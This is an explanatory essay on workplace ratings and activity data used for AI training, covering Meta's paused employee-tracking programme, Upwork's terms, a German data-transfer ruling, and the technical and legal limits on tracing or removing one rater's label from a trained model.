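Employees had little choice about taking part. When one asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", Platformer reported. Meta employees' *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* alleges that some executives could opt out. Other staff got around it by repeatedly ignoring the consent request or disabling the software in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*.

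Meta didn't install MCI in Europe. According to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, the labour-law professor Valerio De Stefano said that it might violate the GDPR there. Italy explicitly prohibits this kind of logging, and Germany allows employers to record keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime. US federal law doesn't limit how employers monitor their workers, though some states require them to disclose it.

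Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that Meta wouldn't use the data for performance reviews or for anything except AI training. On 30 April the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that none of it was used for "surveillance or performance tracking or anything like that", in a leaked recording quoted by Common Dreams (2026). He also said that Meta wanted its own staff as examples because their average intelligence was significantly higher than that of the people a company could hire to do such tasks.

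The difference in wording mattered because Meta was about to lay off around 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Choosing whom to lay off isn't a performance review, so a promise about reviews might not cover it, while Stone's broader version would.

After weeks of protest, Meta announced in a memo that employees could pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and that it was widening the grounds for an exemption. It added that strict controls gave only a few engineers access to the raw data. On 22 June, a Meta engineer issued a security notice saying that anyone in the company could open databases containing MCI data, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Meta paused the programme the same day. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

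Quartz (2026) reports that the exposed material included transcriptions, private conversations and performance-related data. One employee said it also included personal tax and medical records. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar list, based on documents Reuters had reviewed. In May, Quartz had already reported concerns that MCI collected more data than Meta had told its employees and stored it unencrypted.

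MCI was still suspended in mid-September, and by then more than 1,800 employees had signed the petition. Meta hasn't cancelled it but has indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data.

There are no reports that a manager used MCI data to judge anyone, so Meta may well have kept its promise. But while the databases were open, any manager could have looked up a subordinate. The performance-related data also shows that material from work evaluation had entered a store built for AI training, even though Meta wanted to keep the two uses apart.

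### What could verify such a promise

The obvious place to look for evidence of improper access is an access log, which records who opened which file and when. "No indication" of improper access is a weaker statement than "we checked a complete log and nobody opened the files". Even a complete log can show that a manager opened a subordinate's recording but not whether she had it in mind at the next review, and it doesn't track what happens to a file after somebody copies it.

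Performance reviews are poor evidence of whether a firm keeps work evaluation and AI training apart. Futurism reports that Meta now considers employees' use of AI in performance reviews, so it must already measure some of what they do on their computers without using the data collected for training. If a manager tells an employee that she hardly uses the company's coding agent, she can't tell whether the manager learned this from the training data or from another system.

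An outside auditor could test for widespread misuse. Suppose the auditor picks half of the recorded employees at random and locks their recordings away until the reviews are over. The auditor then checks how closely review scores follow something that only the recordings show, such as idle time between clicks. Idle time may well predict reviews in both halves, because people who do less work tend to get worse reviews. But if managers are using the recordings, it should predict reviews better in the half they could open. With 2,000 people in each half, chance moves the difference between the two correlations by a typical

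$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2000} + \frac{1}{2000}} \approx 0.03$$

so a difference of more than about 0.06 would be suspicious. The test would miss a single manager who looked up a single employee. It would also need a company willing to let an outsider lock up its data, and there is no sign that Meta considered anything like it.

Employees can check a little for themselves. The petition points out that California's privacy law gives them a right to know what personal data the company collects about them and how it uses that data, and to ask the company to delete it. A request could show an employee what MCI recorded about her, but she would still have to rely on the company's account of who had looked at it.

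### Appraisals and reviews as training data

There are few documented cases of reuse in the other direction, where someone trains a model on work evaluations. Companies do hold huge numbers of appraisals, call-quality scores and client reviews, which would make inexpensive training labels.

The clearest example comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied an AI assistant that suggests replies to support agents in customer chats. Its developer trained it on past conversations, labelled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer, so the company's judgement of its own staff became a training label. Agents who had the assistant solved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained the most, and the most skilled agents, whose habits the assistant was passing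 on, gained very little. The paper raises the question of whether workers should be paid for such data.

That is one company, and the label was coarse. Developers do want records of real work. Roytburg notes that OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload actual presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, but these files aren't judgements of the people who made them.

Workday, whose software many employers use to manage staff, publishes a list of the data that customers can contribute to its machine-learning features. Workday's *Reference* (2026) includes payroll results, time and absence records, skills, training and several kinds of profile. No category is named for performance reviews, but "Talent Profile Data" is broad enough that it might cover them. An administrator can run a report that shows the individual fields, and also decides whether to contribute the data. Employers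 can exclude some categories for particular countries, but the list doesn't describe any way for an individual employee to refuse.

The lack of documented cases doesn't show that reuse is rare. A company that trains an internal tool on its own appraisals has little reason to announce it, and the disclosure laws discussed earlier mostly cover models that developers offer to the public. Appraisals are also worse training labels than they seem, because managers inflate scores that affect pay, and some companies may have tried them and given up.

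### What Upwork's terms cover

Client reviews of freelancers are the other large collection of ratings of people's work. Upwork changed its terms on AI training, effective 5 January 2026. According to a summary by Terms.Law (2025), Upwork may use finished work and attachments to train models "exclusively for you". These models help a user draft or find things and aren't meant to improve the service for others. Conversations in Upwork's messaging system are another category.

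Upwork users take part in AI training unless they opt out. Users who haven't opted out grant Upwork an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence to use what they send or receive on the platform, according to the clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *AI Training License on User Content and Work Product*. Upwork confirms on its help page that it may keep training on content from before an opt-out. Nobody can opt out of the models that detect fraud or protect users' safety.

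Neither the clause nor the help page mentions the stars and comments that a client leaves at the end of a job, so it is unclear whether these reviews are used for training. But clients also judge work in their messages, for example by writing "the logo is too busy, please try again", and the terms cover those messages. A company can leave its formal review system out of training and still train on many client judgements.

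Upwork has an unusually good rule for the messages and work from a contract. It uses them only if the client and the freelancer are both opted in, so either can keep the material out. This suits a rating of someone's work, which under *Nowak* is the personal data of both the rater and the person rated. But the default weakens the rule, because people who have never opened the settings are treated as having agreed.

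The help page also lists benefits that clients can expect, now or later, from sharing their data. One is an automated first check of whether a freelancer's work meets the client's needs. Material from past jobs may therefore help train a model that evaluates the same freelancer's later work. A promise not to use training data in evaluations wouldn't prevent this, because the client would see only the output of a model trained on the old data, not the data itself.

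### The Workday case in Germany

One court case comes close to this problem, though it concerned software testing, not AI training. In 2017 a German company planned to move its staff records to Workday, and it sent real employees' data to its parent company to test the new system. A works agreement, a contract between an employer and the elected works council, allowed it to transfer certain details for this purpose, including names, start dates, places of work, and work phone numbers and email addresses. The company also transferred salaries, home addresses, dates of birth, marital status, and social security and tax numbers.

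An employee sued for €3,000. The case went to the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2024 that a works agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements and that national courts must be free to review whether it does. In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200. It found that the company hadn't needed the extra data for the test and that the employee's loss of control over that data was a harm in itself.

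The award is only €200. If 10,000 employees each won that amount, the company would owe €2 million, but most people won't go through years of litigation for so little. The ruling still helps workers because the court didn't require proof that anyone had misused the data, and people can rarely find out whether a copy of their file has affected them.

The works agreement also made the breach easy to prove, because it listed the data the company could transfer. Anyone could compare that list with what the company had sent and see that the salary and home address weren't on it. Meta's employees had no such list. Stone said Meta had safeguards for "sensitive content" but didn't explain what the software would leave out.

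### Peer reviews that people donate

Scientific peer review is also a form of work evaluation. Reviewers score a paper and write reports on it, which help determine whether the paper is published and, over time, who gets hired. These reports would be valuable to researchers who study how people judge texts or who train models to help with reviewing.

ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main language-technology conferences, asks reviewers for separate permission to use their reports as research data. It also asks the authors, and adds a report to the dataset only if both agree. Reviewers who refuse do the same job, so the conference still gets its evaluations.

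Requiring both the reviewer and the author to agree shrinks the dataset. If 60% of reviewers and 50% of authors agreed, independently of one another, only 30% of the reports would be available. Those reports would probably also be more favorable than average, because authors have less reason to share a harsh review. Anyone training a model on them would have to account for that bias.

When the organisers ask for consent also matters. A reviewer who agrees before writing her report may polish it because she expects strangers to read it. If the organisers ask after she has submitted it, her answer can't affect the evaluation the conference receives.

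The scheme works partly because reviewers can easily refuse. ACL Rolling Review doesn't pay them, so they don't depend on it for income. An employer who copied the scheme would need an outsider to collect the answers, as in the phone company example.

### Safeguards inside a company

These cases suggest what a company would need to do to keep the two uses of its ratings apart. The phone company, for example, scores its agents' support calls for coaching and bonuses and also wants to train a support chatbot.

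A firm trying to keep the two uses apart would start by keeping two stores of data, run by different teams, one for managing agents and one for training AI. Splitting the data limits the damage if access controls fail. At Meta, one such failure exposed recordings, private conversations and performance data together. The training store could identify each agent by a code that appears nowhere else, and someone outside both teams could hold the key linking codes to names. An agent could then still ask the company to remove her calls, but a manager who got into the training store couldn't simply search for her name. This works for scores and edited transcripts, but it wouldn't work for MCI's screenshots, which often show whose screen it is.

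Each record would also carry a purpose tag, a field that lists what the company may use the record for. A supervisor's score of 2 might have the tags "coaching" and "bonus". The program that assembles training data would reject every record without the tag "training", so someone would have to add that tag deliberately before the score could be used, and the system would log who did. Every copy of the data has to include the tags. If an analyst exports the scores to a spreadsheet without them, the next person to open the file won't know that the scores' use is restricted.

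Tags and access limits enforce only the rules the company has chosen, and the company can change those rules. An agreement with the workers' representatives makes that harder. The German case suggests that the agreement should list the exact data fields and uses, because a specific list makes a breach easy to demonstrate. It should also specify what happens to data collected before a rule change, and cover layoffs, discipline and the allocation of work as well as performance reviews.

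The agreement would have to cover models trained on the scores as well as the scores themselves. Suppose the agents allow the company to train on their scores, and the company builds a reward model that predicts how a supervisor would rate a reply. It can now run that model on every call each agent takes, whereas a supervisor might have listened to two a month. This changes how the agents are evaluated, even though no score has left the training store and no manager has opened a file she shouldn't have. If the agents want to prevent this, the agreement has to bar the company from using a model trained on their scores to evaluate them.

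Finally, an auditor from outside the company would have to check the separation. The auditor would need access to both stores, the logs and the programs that read the tags, and should report to the workers' representatives as well as to management. A company with 30 employees won't pay for this. Its supervisor who scores the calls may well also pick the training examples, in which case separate stores and access limits achieve very little.

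## Whether a rating can be traced and withdrawn after training

Suppose the annotator in Lyon picked goldfish poem A last spring, agreed that a developer could train on her choice, and now wants to withdraw it. If the developer kept good records, someone can find her row and delete it in a minute. But by then the developer has used the row to train a reward model, and the reward model to train a chatbot. Other developers may also have trained models on the chatbot's output. How fully she can withdraw depends on how much of her label's influence can be removed from all these models.

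### One label through four stages

| Where the label has gone | What is left of it there | What deletion would take |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A row with the request, both poems and her choice | Finding the row in every copy, including copies that other people downloaded |
| Reward model | A slight change in the scores of many answers | Training the reward model again without the row |
| Chatbot | A slight change in what it writes | Repeating the reinforcement learning with the new reward model |
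| Models trained on the chatbot's answers | Probably a fainter change | Generating those answers again and retraining every such model |

Even in the dataset, a rating can be hard to trace. A developer with a file like Scale AI's sample can't tell which row came from a particular rater unless the vendor can match the file's task numbers to the rater's account.

Retraining a model to remove a rating costs less than retraining it to remove most other training data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a developer often can't simply retrain a language model to honour an erasure request, because the energy alone can cost several million dollars. But preference labels are used late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, so a developer that saved a copy of the model from before it was trained on any ratings only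 has to repeat the later stages. With DPO, it would restart from that copy and leave out the pair whose rating was withdrawn.

Repeated rounds of rating make an exact deletion much harder. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and the labels from each stage slightly changed the model whose answers annotators compared in the next. If Meta dropped a first-stage label and retrained on all the others, it would still be using comparisons of answers that the model might never have written without that label. To undo the label completely, Meta would have to generate new answers and pay people to rate them. Cursor would have the same problem several times a day, because programmers react to suggestions from a model trained partly on earlier reactions.

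Withdrawing a rating could also mean two different things. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for also removing the behaviour those examples represent. If one of 700 people who preferred poem A withdraws, untraining very slightly changes the chatbot's odds of writing tidy couplets, and it goes on writing them. Unlearning would stop the couplets and overrule the other 699 people. The annotator in Lyon can reasonably ask for untraining, but she couldn't tell from the chatbot's poems whether the developer had done it.

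### Estimating what one label changed

The developer could find out what her label did by training twice, once with it and once without. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the difference from a single training run. If the developer removes label i from a set of n, the model's parameters θ change by roughly

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i$$

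where ℓ_i is the reward model's loss on that label. The gradient ∇ℓ_i measures how the loss on that label changes with the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the labels curves. Where it curves sharply, removing one label moves the parameters very little.

If the gap between the two goldfish poems' scores is the only parameter and A gets 700 of 1,000 votes, H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A vote for A has a gradient of −0.3, so removing one should change the gap by −0.3/(1,000 × 0.21), or −0.0014. Refitting without that vote gives the same result. A vote for B has a gradient of 0.7, so removing one changes the gap by 0.0033. A dissenting vote therefore has more than twice the effect of a majority vote here.

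Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the idea to a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. They scored each label by its effect on L_val, the loss on a small set of trusted labels:

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i$$

A positive score means that giving the label more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels. The model had 42 million adjustable parameters, so the matrix H would have nearly two quadrillion entries. The researchers approximated H and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compression took 11 hours for 100,000 labels, and computing the scores then took about a minute and a half.

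To test the method, they took 15,000 of Anthropic's public preference labels and flipped about 7% of them to favour longer answers. A random flipped label got a more suspicious score than a random untouched one 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For labels flipped to favour flattery, the figure was 71%. They then ran the method on the original labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100.

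This is good evidence that influence functions can find bad labels, but weaker evidence that they can measure what one rater's label did. The experiments tested how the method ranks labels, not the accuracy of its estimate for any single label. Min and colleagues say the error in these estimates may grow with model size, and that checking it against an exact calculation is infeasible for large language models. The scores also depend on the trusted set, and the 80% fell to 62% when they took that set from a different dataset.

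The estimates also cover only the reward model. Extending them to the chatbot takes a lot of computation because, as *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains, calculating gradients for reinforcement learning usually requires the model to generate new answers.

Tracing labels could also work against raters. In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated an expert who labels a few hundred pairs and a less skilled annotator who labels thousands. They used influence scores to adjust the second annotator's priorities, and agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%. They present this as help for annotators, but a vendor could just as easily total each person's scores and drop those with the worst results. A record of how labels affected training would then be used to evaluate the people who gave them.

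### Testing whether a developer used a pair

Using influence functions requires the developer's cooperation. A membership inference test is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such a test for preference labels. For a request x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it calculates

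$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

where π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π_ref is that of the model before preference training. Suppose training made poem A 1.8 times as likely and poem B half as likely. The score is 1.3. If a pair the developer never used typically scores about 0.2, then 1.3 suggests that this pair was in the data.

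They tried the test on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the preferred answer was the one with more votes. With Mistral 7B trained by DPO, a used pair scored higher than an unused one 93% of the time. When the same model was trained through a reward model and PPO, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing. This fits how the methods work, since DPO adjusts the chatbot directly on the pairs. The task also matters, as even DPO gave just 56% on film reviews, where the model only had to learn to be positive.

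A figure of 93% does not make the test conclusive for a single label. If the scores of used and unused pairs follow bell curves with the same spread, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unused pairs will catch about two-thirds of the used ones. The test also identifies the pair, not the person who rated it, so if ten annotators compared the same two poems, a positive result can't show whose label the developer used. Running the test also requires probabilities from both models, which most raters of a commercial chatbot can't get.

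*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that guesses which of two known answers a rater preferred. The attacker compares how strongly the trained model favours one answer over the other with how strongly a model that never saw the labels does. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition of membership, under which a pair counts only if it was drawn at least once during training, so a developer may have a label on file that was never used to train a model.

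Other recent work examines reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that this training changes a model's answers to the problems it practised on, in ways a targeted audit can detect. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 known mathematics problems into a training set of 640 and found far weaker traces than ordinary fine-tuning leaves. Both papers concern problems the model practised on, whereas a rating in RLHF is one step further from the chatbot, so its trace is presumably fainter still.

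A reward model can leak more about its training data if it stays in use after training. Some services generate several answers to a request and use a reward model to pick the best. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that an attacker could send many requests built around a pair of answers, see which kind comes back, and gradually learn whether the pair was in the training data.

RLHF leaves weak traces, which protects raters from snooping but also stops them from checking up on a developer. If the test barely distinguishes used pairs from unused ones, the annotator in Lyon can't use it to find out whether the developer removed hers.

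### Limiting a label's effect in advance

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a label before training starts. A training method has this property, with privacy parameter ε, if for every possible result

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{she chose } A) \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P(\text{result} \mid \text{she chose } B)$$

and the same holds with A and B swapped. A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely if she had made the other choice.

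The simplest way to achieve this is to flip some labels at random, a trick that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) adapted it to reward models. In the version that *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out, the chance of flipping each binary label is

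$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 1, each rating has a 27% chance of being flipped. Someone who sees "A" in the record knows that the rater probably chose A, but the rater can always say that it was flipped.

Flipping dilutes the data. If 70% of raters prefer A, the record will show 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 59%. A reward model trained on that would learn a gap of 0.37 instead of 0.85, and with β at 0.5 the odds multiplier would be about 2 instead of 5.4. But the developer knows the flip rate, so it can correct for it. Let d be the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The corrected loss is

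$$\frac{-(1-q)\log\sigma(d) + q\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2q}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores A 0.8 above B. The corrected loss is −0.09 if the recorded choice is A and 1.64 if it is B. When a rater really chose A, the record is A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.37, which equals the ordinary loss for her true choice. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also derives a loss for training on wrong labels, but in its setting the errors are accidental and nobody chooses their rate.

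The correction removes the bias but not the noise, so the developer would need about 5.4 times as many labels to estimate the 70% as precisely as before. That is a serious cost for a company that buys ratings at several dollars each.

In return, the protection covers every stage in the table. The guarantee holds for anything a developer computes from the flipped labels, including the reward model, the chatbot and any model later trained on the chatbot's answers. If the vendor flips the labels before sending them and deletes the originals, nobody after the vendor ever has her true choice.

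However, the guarantee covers only the choice, and the vendor still passes on the request, both answers and any written reason. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to protect the whole record instead, and applies the privacy method only while training the reward model.

Under differential privacy, the developer keeps using the label but limits what it can reveal, so this isn't a form of withdrawal either. The limit may satisfy a rater who worries about exposure, but not one who objects to helping build the model at all.

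### Protecting a rater who gave 500 labels

Flipping each label with a 27% chance hides a single answer fairly well, but it doesn't hide a pattern across many answers from the same person. Suppose annotator 17 from the earlier example, who picked the more left-wing answer 80% of the time, had compared 500 pairs instead of 100. After the flips, about 319 of her recorded choices would still be left-wing. A rater with no leaning would have about 250, with a standard deviation of 11, so anyone who could group her labels would still see her politics clearly.

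To protect all of her labels together at the same ε, the vendor has to divide ε among them. With m labels the flip chance becomes

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon/m}}$$

which for 500 labels at ε = 1 is 49.95%. The record is then almost pure coin flips. The developer can still correct for them in theory, but it would need about 1.2 million times as many labels to get the same precision.

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) prove that when labels are flipped this way, the error grows as each rater contributes more labels, although more data should reduce it. Their alternative leaves the labels unchanged. At each training step, it averages the gradients from each rater's labels, discards raters whose averages are far from most others, and adds noise to the combined result. With this method, the error shrinks as each rater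 contributes more labels.

They tested it on summaries, simulating 1,800 contributors who each provided 50 labels. GPT-4 then compared the results with those of the model before preference training. At ε = 8, a model with 2 billion parameters won 63% of the comparisons. At ε = 3 it won only 39%, so skipping the ratings would have worked better. But ε = 8 is a loose privacy guarantee, since one person's labels can change the odds of a result by a factor of up to about 3,000. Whoever trains the model also has to hold everyone's true labels, and discarding outliers may exclude people with unusual tastes.

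A formal guarantee may not be enough in practice either. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) ran membership tests on models trained by DPO and found that private fine-tuning didn't reduce the leakage enough. Training on synthetic preference data generated under differential privacy brought the test results close to chance.

### Removing labels from a trained model

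A developer that didn't take precautions has to remove the label after training. The reliable method is to retrain the model without it. Certified unlearning is an alternative that takes less computation. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) defines it as altering the model so that it behaves like one retrained without the data, within a proven margin of error.

Most research on preference data has a different aim. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, remove labels to fix bad answers. They can't delete a label directly from a chatbot trained by RLHF, because the label compares two answers and the chatbot only produces one. So they first find the labels that seem responsible for a bad answer and adjust the reward model's parameters to make those labels less probable. Then they fine-tune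 the chatbot using the altered reward model.

The answers improved after this treatment. On one dialogue task, with GPT-4 as the judge, a small model trained with PPO beat its starting version 68% of the time before the treatment and 78.5% after it. But these results measure the quality of the answers, not whether the model now resembles one that was never trained on the labels.

The method also doesn't suit a rater who withdraws. Removing one vote for poem A should barely change the gap between the scores, but training backwards on that vote has no natural stopping point, and with enough steps the reward model would score B higher. Liu and colleagues also restrict the fine-tuning to requests with bad answers and penalise changes elsewhere. Retraining would eliminate the labels' influence on the whole model, which the rater wants but Liu and colleagues count as a drawback.

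*Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) comes closer, because it compares several methods on preference data, including full retraining, and checks the results with membership tests. But its purpose is to improve alignment at a lower cost. No published study seems to have removed the labels of a group of withdrawn raters from a large chatbot and compared the result with full retraining.

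*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that deleting even a very small group of examples can cause a retrained model to learn a feature that the original never learned. An unlearning method that adjusts the original model instead of retraining can miss that feature. Removing one vote out of 1,000 on the goldfish poems is very unlikely to have this effect, but removing the ratings of the only annotators who speak a certain language might.

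Exact removal is possible in some small problems. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) describes an algorithm that can delete one user's data completely. On average, deletion takes about $\rho\sqrt{\ln T}$ times as much computation as retraining, where $T$ is the number of training episodes and $\rho$ measures how much one user can change the outcome. With a million episodes and $\rho$ at 0.01, that is roughly 4%. The developer has to use this algorithm from the start, and a smaller $\rho$ makes the system learn more slowly. The algorithm also works only for problems with a manageable number of situations and actions, and a chatbot has too many.

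For now, the practical option is to collect withdrawal requests and leave those annotators' labels out of the next training run. Suppose 1% of the 6,400 annotators behind a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference withdraw each year. Retraining after each withdrawal would take 64 runs a year, while retraining quarterly would take four. A developer that already trains new reward models regularly could exclude the labels at almost no extra cost. Models it had already released would still be influenced by the labels until those models were retired.

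### What European law can require

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can sometimes have their personal data erased, for instance when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. That may not help the annotator in Lyon, because if the vendor relies on her contract, she has no legal consent to withdraw. Users can object instead if a company collects their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings under legitimate interest. Even where someone did consent, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier training unlawful.

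The rules are stricter if the training was unlawful. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, issued on 17 December 2024, covers when an AI model counts as anonymous and how unlawful development affects its later use, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* describes the opinion's three scenarios. In two of them, the model still contains personal data, and either the company that trained it or a different one deploys it. In the third, a company makes the model anonymous before it is deployed. If the company can show that running the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR stops applying to that use, and the unlawful training doesn't affect its lawfulness.

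For the first scenario, the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists possible remedies, from a fine to erasing some people's data, the whole dataset or the model itself. The choice depends on what is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain the model instead. William Fry, another law firm, warns that a company using someone else's model may also face sanctions if it didn't look into how the model was developed.

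A developer that used RLHF could cite the 52% figure as evidence that its chatbot doesn't reveal individual ratings, while one that used DPO would find that harder to argue. Either could add that a pair of answers and a choice rarely identify the rater. A regulator is therefore unlikely to order a developer to delete a chatbot over one annotator's labels. It would have a stronger case if a company had collected an entire dataset of ratings unlawfully and could still link them to people.

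The opinion also favours acting early. Slaughter and May mentions an unconditional opt-out from the outset as one of the measures that can help a company rely on legitimate interest. For ratings, this would avoid most of the technical problems of removing a label after training, because the label would never have been used.

### American orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. It first did so in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Mintz (2024). The order covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021, the FTC gave Everalbum, which ran a photo app, 90 days to delete the models it had developed with illegally collected data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* reports that this data was users'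 photos and videos.

No such order seems to have concerned ratings of AI outputs or of people's work, but the wording would suit them. Because "in whole or in part" requires no estimate of how much a label mattered, a record showing that the company trained on the label could be enough. The phrase could arguably also cover a chatbot that learned from the ratings only through a reward model.

The FTC has become less keen on deletion as a remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that on 30 March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, described deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures". Law360 also quotes Meador as saying that all options remained on the table. Since its change of leadership, the FTC has set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr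 Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets this as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair. Such harm would be hard to show for a single label, and raters can't bring a case under the FTC's statute themselves.
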